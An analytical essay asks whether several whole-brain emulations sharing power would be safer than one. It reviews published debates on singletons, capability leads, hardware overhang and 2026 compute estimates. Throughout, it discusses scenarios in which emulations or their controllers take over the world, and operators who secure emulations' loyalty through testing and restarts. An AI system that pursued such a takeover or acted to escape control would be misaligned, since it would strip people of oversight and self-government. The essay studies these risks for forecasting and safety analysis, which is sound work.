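# Would several whole-brain emulations stay equal in power, and would that be safer than relying on one?

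## Whole-brain emulations and the argument for having several

A whole-brain emulation, often called an "upload" or an "em", is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Since the 1990s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what would happen if someone built one, including how it would affect the distribution of power. Some writers hold that if emulations came to run companies, armies or governments, people would be safer if several rose together with similar strength, and each had to take the others into account, than if everyone depended on a single emulation or a single controller.

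### How an emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the work into scanning a brain, modelling it and running the model. To scan a brain, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. With present methods this destroys the brain. Software then builds a model from the images by tracing every neuron through the stack of slices, identifying its type and connections, and estimating the numbers that govern how it responds. The model lists the brain's parts and gives rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. A computer runs the model by applying those rules repeatedly, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

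Emulating a brain does not require understanding how it produces thought. In a 1994 essay for the magazine *Extropy*, the economist Robin Hanson compared it to porting software. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of machine without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it was written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of neurons and synapses. How much detail the model needs is an open question. In an informal poll at a 2007 Oxford workshop, most experts chose a level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. Two thought that early emulations might have to model the states of protein complexes.

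Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, and the distinction affects whether anyone should trust the result. If x(t) is the brain's state at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs, then x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of O, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not.

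Even a good emulation would eventually diverge from its original, because brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so small differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict standard, that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the person might well have done, though perhaps not exactly what the person would have done. Two copies of one emulation will also diverge in this way once their experiences differ.

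No one has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of single synapses measures about one cubic millimetre. The largest brain map to date, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly.

### Copies, speed and saved states

Whoever controls an emulation's file can copy the emulation, speed it up, and save and restore it, none of which anyone can do to a biological person.

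Copying probably has the largest consequences. A lawyer takes decades to raise and train, whereas a copy of an emulated lawyer can start work at once. Hanson concluded that the emulation population could grow as fast as factories made hardware, provided somebody would pay for it. He thought that if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every job. Copying would give anyone who wants to rule a staff that needs no recruiting and whose members start out with the same aims. All copies descended from one scanned person form a lineage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group.

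An emulation's speed depends on the computer running it. Hanson estimated that an emulation with a nanomechanical brain, in a body about 7 millimetres tall, could think and move about 260 times as fast as an ordinary person while drawing 16 watts. It could do more than eight months of thinking in a day. This speed would be less useful when the emulation had to wait for machinery or slower colleagues. Hanson expected that the first emulations would work mostly among ordinary people and would often find very high speeds not worth the cost of the hardware.

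Saved states are a kind of life insurance for an emulation, since a backup can take over if the running copy is destroyed. They also help an operator control emulations. Shulman describes how an operator could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and then staff a whole bureaucracy or police force from a saved state that had proved loyal. Restarting everyone from that state at intervals would limit value drift, the change in what a mind cares about as it runs and learns. But copies can also be stolen. Hanson warned that an emulation who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of duplicates tortured into slavery.

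These abilities belong first to the owner of the hardware, who may not be the emulation. Hanson returned to this point in a 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He suggested that, depending on local politics, cheap emulations might live as undocumented illegals, as legal slaves of their makers, as free minds who rent their hardware and face "eviction" when they fall behind, or as free minds in debt whose creditors can repossess them. If one company runs emulations of ten different people in its data centre, it can pause nine of them and make a thousand copies of the tenth. The company therefore holds the power, even if the ten emulations disagree about everything.

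Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who debated Hanson, doubted that ownership would matter for long. He thought it historically unrealistic that biological humans could stay in control of a smarter, faster and far more numerous population of emulations, and treat them as goods, for more than a week. Carl Shulman, who joined the debate as a guest, pictured a government that avoids the conflict by scanning only people whose loyalty it has tested, so that owner and emulations want the same thing. On any of these views, the number of powers depends on how many parties can decide what a body of emulations does and cannot be switched off by anyone else, rather than on the number of emulations.

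### Leads, singletons and balances

At one extreme there is only one such party. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom also gives the example of a "transcending upload", an emulation that is enhanced until it is superintelligent and then comes to dominate the world.

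So a singleton may contain many minds. Yudkowsky suggested one of this kind as a fallback, in case no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over. Emulations would set up a constitutional operating system and control its root account, which has unlimited permissions, by majority vote.

In a balance of power, several parties stand at the top and none can overrule the others, because the others can resist, singly or together. Whether emulations would ever reach that position depends partly on leads, meaning the calendar time by which one project or group is ahead of the next. A lead becomes a decisive advantage when it is long enough to let its holder disarm or overrule everyone else. How many months that takes depends on how fast the technology is moving.

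### From 1994 to 2025

Hanson's *Extropy* essay is mostly about wages and population and treats conquest as a side issue. He saw no clear military implications in uploading beyond the general risks of change and the danger that the change would be sudden. He observed that most societies contain subgroups that could seize power if they coordinated, but that these subgroups rarely try. For example, short people do not massacre tall people, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be the next target. He recommended that ordinary people let uploads live, work and trade among them. He opposed delaying the technology because the supporting tools would keep improving, which would make a later transition more abrupt.

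The workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap deliberately left out social consequences, but the 2008 debate covered them. Hanson argued that dozens of groups would attempt an emulation once a one-per-cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, and he expected information about its methods to leak. He concluded that no project could take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. A leading nation might at most dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

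Shulman answered that copying makes it easy to build a cartel. A project could scan a few skilled people who shared an ideology and copy them, giving it millions of experts who agreed where it could once hire only thousands. A state that did this with its own server farms could extend its control to the rest of the planet and become a singleton. Hanson thought this paranoid. He saw emulation as no more winner-take-all than most other technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs. Shulman replied that there are two ways out of an unstable arms race, treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties. Yudkowsky objected to plurality itself, arguing that when many independent parties can attack one another, they waste vast resources on defence and race to seize whatever is unclaimed.

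Shulman developed his side of the dispute at an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and then in his paper on superorganisms. He wrote in the paper that cohesive lineages would make a singleton easier to form, including one with objectionable values, but also that distrustful lineages could use joint teams of copies to police a treaty. Hanson responded at length on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, where he grouped the paper with the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

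By 2012, an advocate of building emulations had argued that humans already live in a balance of intelligence with one another and that uploading would preserve it. In a September 2025 online debate about uploading as a way to avoid disaster from AI, the proposal was to emulate more than ten people once the technology had been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. Under this proposal, if a few emulations turned out to be dangerous, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Critics answered that large differences in power have always invited abuse and that emulation would permit larger ones than ever before. One critic added that emulations on a private server cannot rise up against a government that neglects their rights.

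### The argument in six premises

The case for several emulations rests on six premises, which people in these debates have mostly left implicit or defended one at a time.

1. A gradual rise keeps leads small in effect. If capability doubles slowly compared with the gaps between projects, the project in front never gets far enough ahead to disarm the rest. This is false if even a modest edge is enough for conquest. It is beside the point if the rise is not gradual, for instance because the first successful project finds enough idle computing power to run an enormous population at once.

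2. The leader's gains do not compound. Being ahead may bring money and prestige, but it does not make the leader's capability grow at a faster rate than its rivals' capability. This is false if the leader can set copies of its best engineers to improving the emulations themselves, and can keep what they learn from leaking.

3. The emulations are separate powers, not one bloc. Each has aims of its own and the means to pursue them against the wishes of the others. This is false if they are copies of one person who still agree, if one owner controls all their hardware, or if supposed rivals have secretly joined forces.

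4. Comparable powers restrain each other. A party tempted to seize control, or to prey on people who cannot defend themselves, expects the others to notice and to resist effectively, and so it holds back. This is false if a first strike beats any defence. It is also false if each power leaves the resisting to somebody else, or if the strong do better by dividing the spoils among themselves.

5. Plurality under mutual restraint is safer than one trusted mind. "Safer" means a lower chance that any party, or any conflict between parties, kills or permanently subjugates everyone else. Bostrom gives the usual reason for believing it when he says of a singleton that all the eggs are in one basket. But it is not enough that a single mind could go wrong. The dangers of a group, which include war, arms races and the chance that one of its members is malevolent, must come to less than the danger from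 one mind that people have chosen and tested with care. If they come to more, the premise is false.

6. The arrangement lasts. The balance has to survive while emulations copy themselves, learn, alter their own minds, merge and disappear, and at a speed-up of 260 a single decade contains 2,600 years of experience. This is false if one lineage eventually outgrows the rest, or if all of them drift towards aims that nobody would have accepted at the start.

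The premises about leads and compounding matter most if a balance of power is supposed to arise from competition between projects. People could also try to create several powers on purpose, for example by treaty. Success would then depend less on how the race went and more on getting the leading project to agree while it still had a reason to.

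## What comparable capability means and how a lead grows

Two groups of emulations have comparable capability if they can get about as much done in the same month. That depends on how many copies each group runs, how fast the copies run, how good each mind is at its work and how well the group is organised. More hardware lets a group run more copies or run them faster, but it does not improve talent, which depends mostly on whom the project scanned and trained.

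### Same hardware, different powers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. An operator with fixed computing power can therefore run a thousand copies at normal speed or one copy at a thousand times normal speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that a faster emulation needs more computing power but about the same memory. The thousand copies would therefore cost somewhat more than the single fast one, because they would need far more memory.

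Suppose one group chooses the thousand copies and a rival chooses the fast one. Over a calendar year, each does 1,000 years of thinking. The thousand copies can guard a thousand doors or hold a thousand conversations with ordinary people at once, while the fast emulation would spend almost all of any such conversation waiting for the other person to finish a sentence. If a crisis requires a plan within the hour, however, the fast emulation has about six weeks to think, while the thousand copies have an hour each and spend part of it dividing up the work. But Hanson expects minds to become inflexible and uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, which for the fast emulation means within a few months. Its operator could restart it from a saved state, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

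For research, we can roughly estimate the difference between one emulation running a thousand times as fast and a thousand copies running at normal speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model in which the rate of technological progress rises with the number of researchers raised to the power 3/4, because people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In that model, a thousand researchers make progress about 178 times as fast as one. A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* considers a lower exponent of 0.4, which would make a thousand researchers only about 16 times as fast as one. A single researcher running a thousand times as fast does a thousand times as much work in a year, provided that nothing has to wait for a slow experiment. On these figures, the fast emulation would outpace the thousand copies by a factor of about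 6 to 63. If the research required many slow experiments, the copies could make faster progress instead.

The economist Phil Trammell thinks such formulas still overstate what large groups can do. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell also suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand copies of one person would have the same problem, since they would start with the same blind spots.

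Organisation can make up for some of this. In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson compares giving two closely coordinated tasks to two emulations that talk now and then with giving both to one faster emulation. The single emulation loses time switching between tasks and is probably less well suited to each, but it doesn't have to explain its work to a colleague. Hanson thought a large organisation might be tempted to fill its top thousand management jobs with one very fast mind. He also expected faster minds to out-think slower ones in negotiations.

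Two groups with equal hardware could be equally good at office work but differ greatly in how quickly they respond to an attack. A balance of power depends on how the groups compare in the abilities that would let one overrule another, such as fighting, breaking into computers, producing weapons or winning allies.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Take whichever of these abilities matters and suppose that it grows by doubling. If the leader starts at C and doubles every D years, then after t years it has reached C × 2^(t/D). A rival that follows the same path but started L years later has had only t − L years to grow, so it has reached C × 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the leader's figure by the rival's gives

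capability ratio = 2^(L/D).

C and t cancel out, so the ratio stays constant as long as both groups keep doubling at the same pace. It depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead.

| Doubling time | Ratio from a one-year lead | Lead needed for a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.05 | about 150 years |
| 1 year | 2 | about 10 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 | about 10 months |
| 2 weeks | about 67 million | about 20 weeks |

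All four doubling times are within the range Hanson has discussed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. Farming and industry each sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250, and he reasoned that if emulations did the same, the economy would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors in fact gives three weeks to three months.) In *The Age of Em* he settled on a few weeks, partly because factories need roughly that long to produce their own mass in new equipment.

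Whether a transition is slow or fast therefore depends on the length of the lead. If emulations doubled their capability every year, the change would feel frantic to people living through it, but a leader one month ahead would be only 1.06 times as capable as its rival. If doubling took 15 years, the change would feel leisurely, but a leader 60 years ahead would be 16 times as capable.

Growth may also speed up. Hanson suggested that if the transition were about as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of leaving its old trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. If a group follows the leader's path L years behind, the ratio between them equals the factor by which the leader has grown over the last L years. At the end of those two years of millionfold growth, a group two years behind would be a million times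 weaker than the leader, even though its lag in years had not changed.

### Bostrom on takeoffs and lags

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar comparison without the formula. He calls the rise from human-level machine intelligence to intelligence vastly beyond that of all humanity combined a "takeoff", and compares its length with the usual gap between rival projects. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, he estimates gaps ranging from one month for putting a person into space to 60 months for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The gap for the atomic bomb was 49 months.

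If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will get an overwhelming lead. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting months or a few years could have either outcome. By the formula, even a 60-month gap produces a ratio of only 1.26 if the doubling time is 15 years. If the doubling time is one year, gaps of one to 60 months produce ratios from 1.06 to 32. If it is one month, the same gaps produce ratios from 2 to about a billion billion, though growth would hit physical limits long before that.

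Two projects can have overlapping takeoffs and still end up with very different capabilities. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead. A project reaches what he calls the crossover after nine months, when the system's own work begins to drive most of its improvement. The leader would then finish the takeoff while its rival was three months short of the crossover. Someone who looked only at the start of this race might expect a balance of power.

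### How large a ratio would be decisive?

Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as one large enough for complete world domination, but he doesn't say what ratio of capability between the leader and its rivals that would take, and the historical cases people cite suggest very different ratios.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that at several moments in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. By 1860, one iron-hulled steamship could defeat a whole fleet of the kind that had been the best in 1850. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer planes would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo then assumes, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano had forecast, that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, which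 shortens the 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years. The time output takes to double shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between the leader's output and a rival's stays the same. If output doubles every 15 years, a 30-year lead is a ratio of only 4, so a modest difference in total output can go with an overwhelming difference in weapons.

Winning battles may not be enough, though. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from before 1989. The American forces were about as far ahead as Kokotajlo's argument requires, but the war still ended in political defeat.

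The Spanish conquests in the Americas and the American nuclear monopoly are harder to interpret. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, in which one participant pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had twice conquered empires of millions. Others replied that disease had helped the Spaniards and that many local rebels had joined them. If the rebels count as part of the winning side, the conquests are weaker evidence of how far a small force can get on technology alone. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in 1945. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States never tried, so even if its advantage was decisive, it did not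 lead to conquest.

The leader's starting size matters too. In the same discussion, Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. A company could therefore be 4,096 times as capable as the next company and still be unable to defy a large state. But between two states or alliances of similar size, a ratio of 4,096 would be decisive on almost any reading of history. It is unclear whether ratios between 2 and 32, which ordinary leads produce when capability doubles every year, would be decisive too.

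### Turning a lead into thinking time

*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon's joint work with Shulman, converts a lead into thinking time. Its starting point is the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If the first project to build emulations had the same lead, and enough hardware to run them a thousand times as fast as a person, it would gain 4,000 years of thinking. Salamon hoped that the leader would spend the time on safety. At the same speed-up, a one-week lead would be worth about 19 years.

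Multiplying the lead by the speed-up gives the time available to each emulation, not how much the project achieves. Whether 4,000 years of thinking would transform the leader depends on how much of its work is thinking. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that higher speed alone should not do much for economic growth. A mind that designs a new chip in an afternoon still has to wait for a factory to make it.

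Salamon's figure also describes the period before the rival has any emulations. Suppose the rival starts four years late and runs its emulations at the same speed. Four years after the rival starts, the leader's longest-running emulation has been thinking for 8,000 years and the rival's for 4,000. After 40 more years, the totals are 48,000 and 44,000. The head start matters less and less unless the leader has used its early thinking to grow faster or seize power.

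### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the rival has to repeat the leader's progress at the same pace. In practice, the rival can buy, steal or copy things that the leader has to discover. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) cites Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. It also argues that a leading country probably couldn't stop others from obtaining its chips or robots and taking them apart.

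Kokotajlo later decided he had made a mistake on this point. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage"), he pictures two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. Once they are up to speed, they are still three seconds apart, but with much more road between them. If 90 per cent of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. If capability doubles every month and sharing of this kind cuts a lead from a year to a month, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls from 4,096 to 2.

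Growth rates can also differ. If the leader doubles every 10 months and the rival every 11, the ratio between them doubles every 110 months. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and today it is about 25 times as high. If income per person had grown at the same rate in both countries, the ratio would have stayed at five.

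Forethought reports that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson observes in *Outside View of Singularity* that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe. He thinks that pioneers displace others less when information spreads easily and economies depend on one another, and he expects only moderate inequality from the next transition. Britain's lead over its neighbours is a better guide to the balance of power than its share of world output, because the neighbours were the countries strong enough to resist it.

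A lead in the laboratory may also shrink before it becomes a lead in output. Hanson argues in *Flexible Law Wins* that where a technology originates matters less than people in technology assume, and that much depends on which places adapt to it quickly. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that direct workers in German factories. The new robots would be in Germany, even though the Americans had the better software. Emulations also need factories to make the computers they run on. Suppose one project finishes its first emulation a year before its rival but takes ten months to assemble the hardware for a large workforce, while the rival has a chip supplier ready and needs only one month. The leader's workforce would then start just three months before the rival's. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 8 times as capable as its rival, rather than the 4,096 times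 that a full year's lead would give.

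## What would make the transition gradual

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recounts that Bostrom gave three reasons in 2014 why emulation might be a safer route to machine intelligence than the alternatives, one of which was a slower takeoff. But an emulation requires several technologies, and how abruptly emulations arrive depends largely on which one matures last.

### Why the order matters

An emulation depends on scanning, on the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model, and on computing. If computing were the last of these to be ready, researchers would already have the scans and the software and would be waiting for hardware to become affordable. The first emulation would use the whole budget of a well-funded project and might run more slowly than a person. More would follow as computing got cheaper. People would also have years of warning, because the same methods would already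 have worked on mice and other small animals.

In that situation, a project's lead depends mostly on its budget. Suppose the cost of running an emulation halves every two years, and two projects have the same scans and software, but one has four times the other's budget. The richer project gets its first emulation four years earlier. If capability doubles every two years, a four-year lead makes the richer project four times as capable as its rival. This matches the ratio of their budgets, so the lead gives the richer project no advantage beyond the one its money already gave it.

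If scanning or neuroscience is the last technology to be ready, there may be a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power already exists to run many or very fast copies as soon as the first emulation works. If the first project can get machines for 100,000 copies, it goes from one emulation to 100,000 in the time it takes to copy the file, while a rival one month behind has none. The doubling formula doesn't describe this jump. The rival can make the same jump a month later, unless the leader has stopped it or bought up the machines. A short lead could therefore be decisive even if growth after the jump were slow.

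An overhang helps only a project that can get access to the machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A small laboratory with the first working emulation would probably have to make a deal with one of them, and the other four could refuse to supply it. If one of the five made the first emulation, it could fill its own data centres without such a deal.

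### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order was. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how often each outcome occurs. In each run, the first emulation arrived at

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

the date when the last of the three technologies was ready.

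To estimate when hardware would be ready, the model randomly drew a level of detail for the simulation, from a range centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and calculated how much computing power that level required. It also drew a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future path for computing power per dollar. Each path was an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of historical data, so progress eventually levelled off. Hardware was ready when the budget could buy enough computing power to run one emulation at normal human speed.

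Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within the following 30 years. He estimated, by analogy with the sequencing of the human genome, that scanning would then take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. He considered neuroscience the hardest part to predict and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

He ran the model 100,000 times. Hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough. Among the rest, the median date for the first emulation was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080.

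Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations a million dollars would pay for on the day the first one worked. When hardware came last, the result was always between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation, because the project had just spent its entire budget, of between a million and a billion dollars, on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most typical results were below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. These extreme cases combined a late breakthrough with a brain that was unexpectedly simple to simulate, and Sandberg was unsure how plausible they were.

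He also considered how much warning people would get. If neuroscience came last, the breakthrough might follow a long period in which the field seemed to be making little progress and few people thought it worth watching. If scanning came last, a few scanned brains might become the templates for a very large number of emulations.

The shares depend heavily on the data about computing. When Sandberg replaced his main dataset with an older one by the economist William Nordhaus, hardware came last in only 32 per cent of runs, scanning in 17 per cent and neuroscience in 51 per cent. An overhang was therefore possible in 68 per cent of runs, up from 43 per cent. When he used a steady exponential trend instead of an S-shaped curve, computing improved more slowly, hardware generally came last, overhangs were mild and the median date moved to 2115.

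Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. It can't be used to predict whether emulations will arrive gradually, but it often produces an overhang under reasonable assumptions. Anyone arguing for several emulations therefore can't simply assume that they will arrive gradually.

### Would an earlier arrival be safer?

If computers keep improving while scanning and neuroscience lag, every year of delay makes a larger overhang possible. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would, broadly speaking, be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Twenty years earlier, Hanson had opposed delay for a similar reason. The argument favours faster progress in scanning and neuroscience, but not in computing, since faster computers would enlarge the overhang.

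Eckersley and Sandberg make a weaker claim that depends more on the scenario. They suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If people had been storing scans for years, a breakthrough in modelling could make it possible to emulate thousands of different people at about the same time, rather than thousands of copies of whoever was scanned first. This would help anyone hoping for a balance of power.

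But the two recommendations can conflict. Scans accumulate only if neuroscience is slow, which also gives computing more time to get ahead. The best case for a balance of power would be early scanning, followed quite soon by an understanding of how to emulate the scanned brains. If that understanding took another 30 years, there would be more people to emulate, but the first successful project would also have far more hardware to fill with emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg add that the danger depends on whether computers can be protected from theft and intrusion.

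Hurrying emulation research could also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that partial brain emulations could give AI developers useful methods before anyone had emulated a whole person. If so, a programme meant to make emulation gradual might bring forward a more dangerous technology. The size of this effect is disputed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would speed up AI by only about a day. The estimate assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of progress in AI, so it would be far too low if AI stalled for lack of an idea that brain research could supply.

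### The bottleneck in 2026

In Sandberg's main set of runs, computing was the most likely of the three to come last. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of data as a more fundamental limit. Researchers need measurements from real brains to set the numbers that determine how each model neuron responds. Datasets that record both the activity and the wiring of the same animal's brain are extremely rare.

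The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is good evidence that computing is not the main obstacle. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet nobody has convincingly emulated the worm. The most complete recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, while the worm is held still.

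Schons, who led the 2025 report, also describes the closest thing so far to a full-sized model of a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of normal speed. They had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses, so better data would have improved the result far more than a faster computer.

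Scanning is advancing quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that having people check the traced neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google's tracing software has since cut that checking about 80-fold, and Schons thinks a mouse map is now possible in about five years for $100 million. A human brain is a much larger job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. This would be a huge industrial project, difficult mostly because of its scale.

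Neuroscience seems to be further behind, especially on how synapses change as a brain learns. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly that walks and grooms itself under the control of 139,255 model neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly cannot form a memory. According to the LessWrong post, this is hard to fix because learning the rules of synaptic change would require watching the same synapses for hours or days inside an intact brain, and the methods that show single synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. An emulation with synapses that cannot change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but then it would fail in ways that no living person does.

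Researchers may first produce emulations that work for a minute, then for an afternoon, then for a month. This makes a sudden breakthrough somewhat less likely than Sandberg's model implies, because in that model the neuroscience is ready on a single date. An emulation that lasts an afternoon could answer questions and then restart from a saved state, but it could hardly run a company or plan a coup. Rivals and governments would see these early versions and have time to prepare. The last steps could still be abrupt if one discovery about long-term learning allowed emulations that had lasted only a day to last for years.

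Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human brain emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but he thinks it could easily cost ten times as much and arrive 20 to 50 years later. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan that its proposer thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Schons also expects the first human model to combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human rather than a copy of a particular person. Most plans for trusted or competing emulations require emulating a chosen person, which would take longer.

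### How many emulations could today's chips run?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running at human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. A straightforward simulation would update every synapse 10,000 times a second and might need as many as a million of these chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those updates would change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, it needs much less computation, and the main constraint is the memory needed to store the state of 170 trillion synapses.

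The post puts that memory at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and 5 petabytes would fill 62,500. Most of the 10,000-to-40,000 range is therefore too low unless engineers can compress the model, for instance by leaving out synapses that have little effect.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, that is enough for 500 to 2,000 emulations, with the chips doing nothing else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate after May, the stock is now about 33 million, enough for roughly 800 to 3,300 emulations. One per cent of that stock would run 8 to 33 emulations.

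These counts are also approximate because H100-equivalents measure how many operations a chip can perform, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, while the number of emulations depends on memory. A new chip with twice the speed of an H100 but the same memory would count as two H100s, even though it could hold no more of a brain than one.

A single project could run far fewer emulations. Epoch AI lists the largest AI data centre in September 2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. If that trend has continued, the largest site would now have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 35 to 150 emulations.

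The owner also couldn't make them very fast. According to the LessWrong post, current chips could run an emulation at up to about five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, the chips would have 10 microseconds for each step, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At five times human speed, the four-year lead that Salamon converted into 4,000 years of thinking would amount to 20 years.

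These emulations would also be expensive. With 20,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. Even if it ran at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. If somebody solved the scanning and neuroscience problems tomorrow, the result would therefore look much like Sandberg's hardware-limited runs, with a few costly emulations thinking at roughly human speed.

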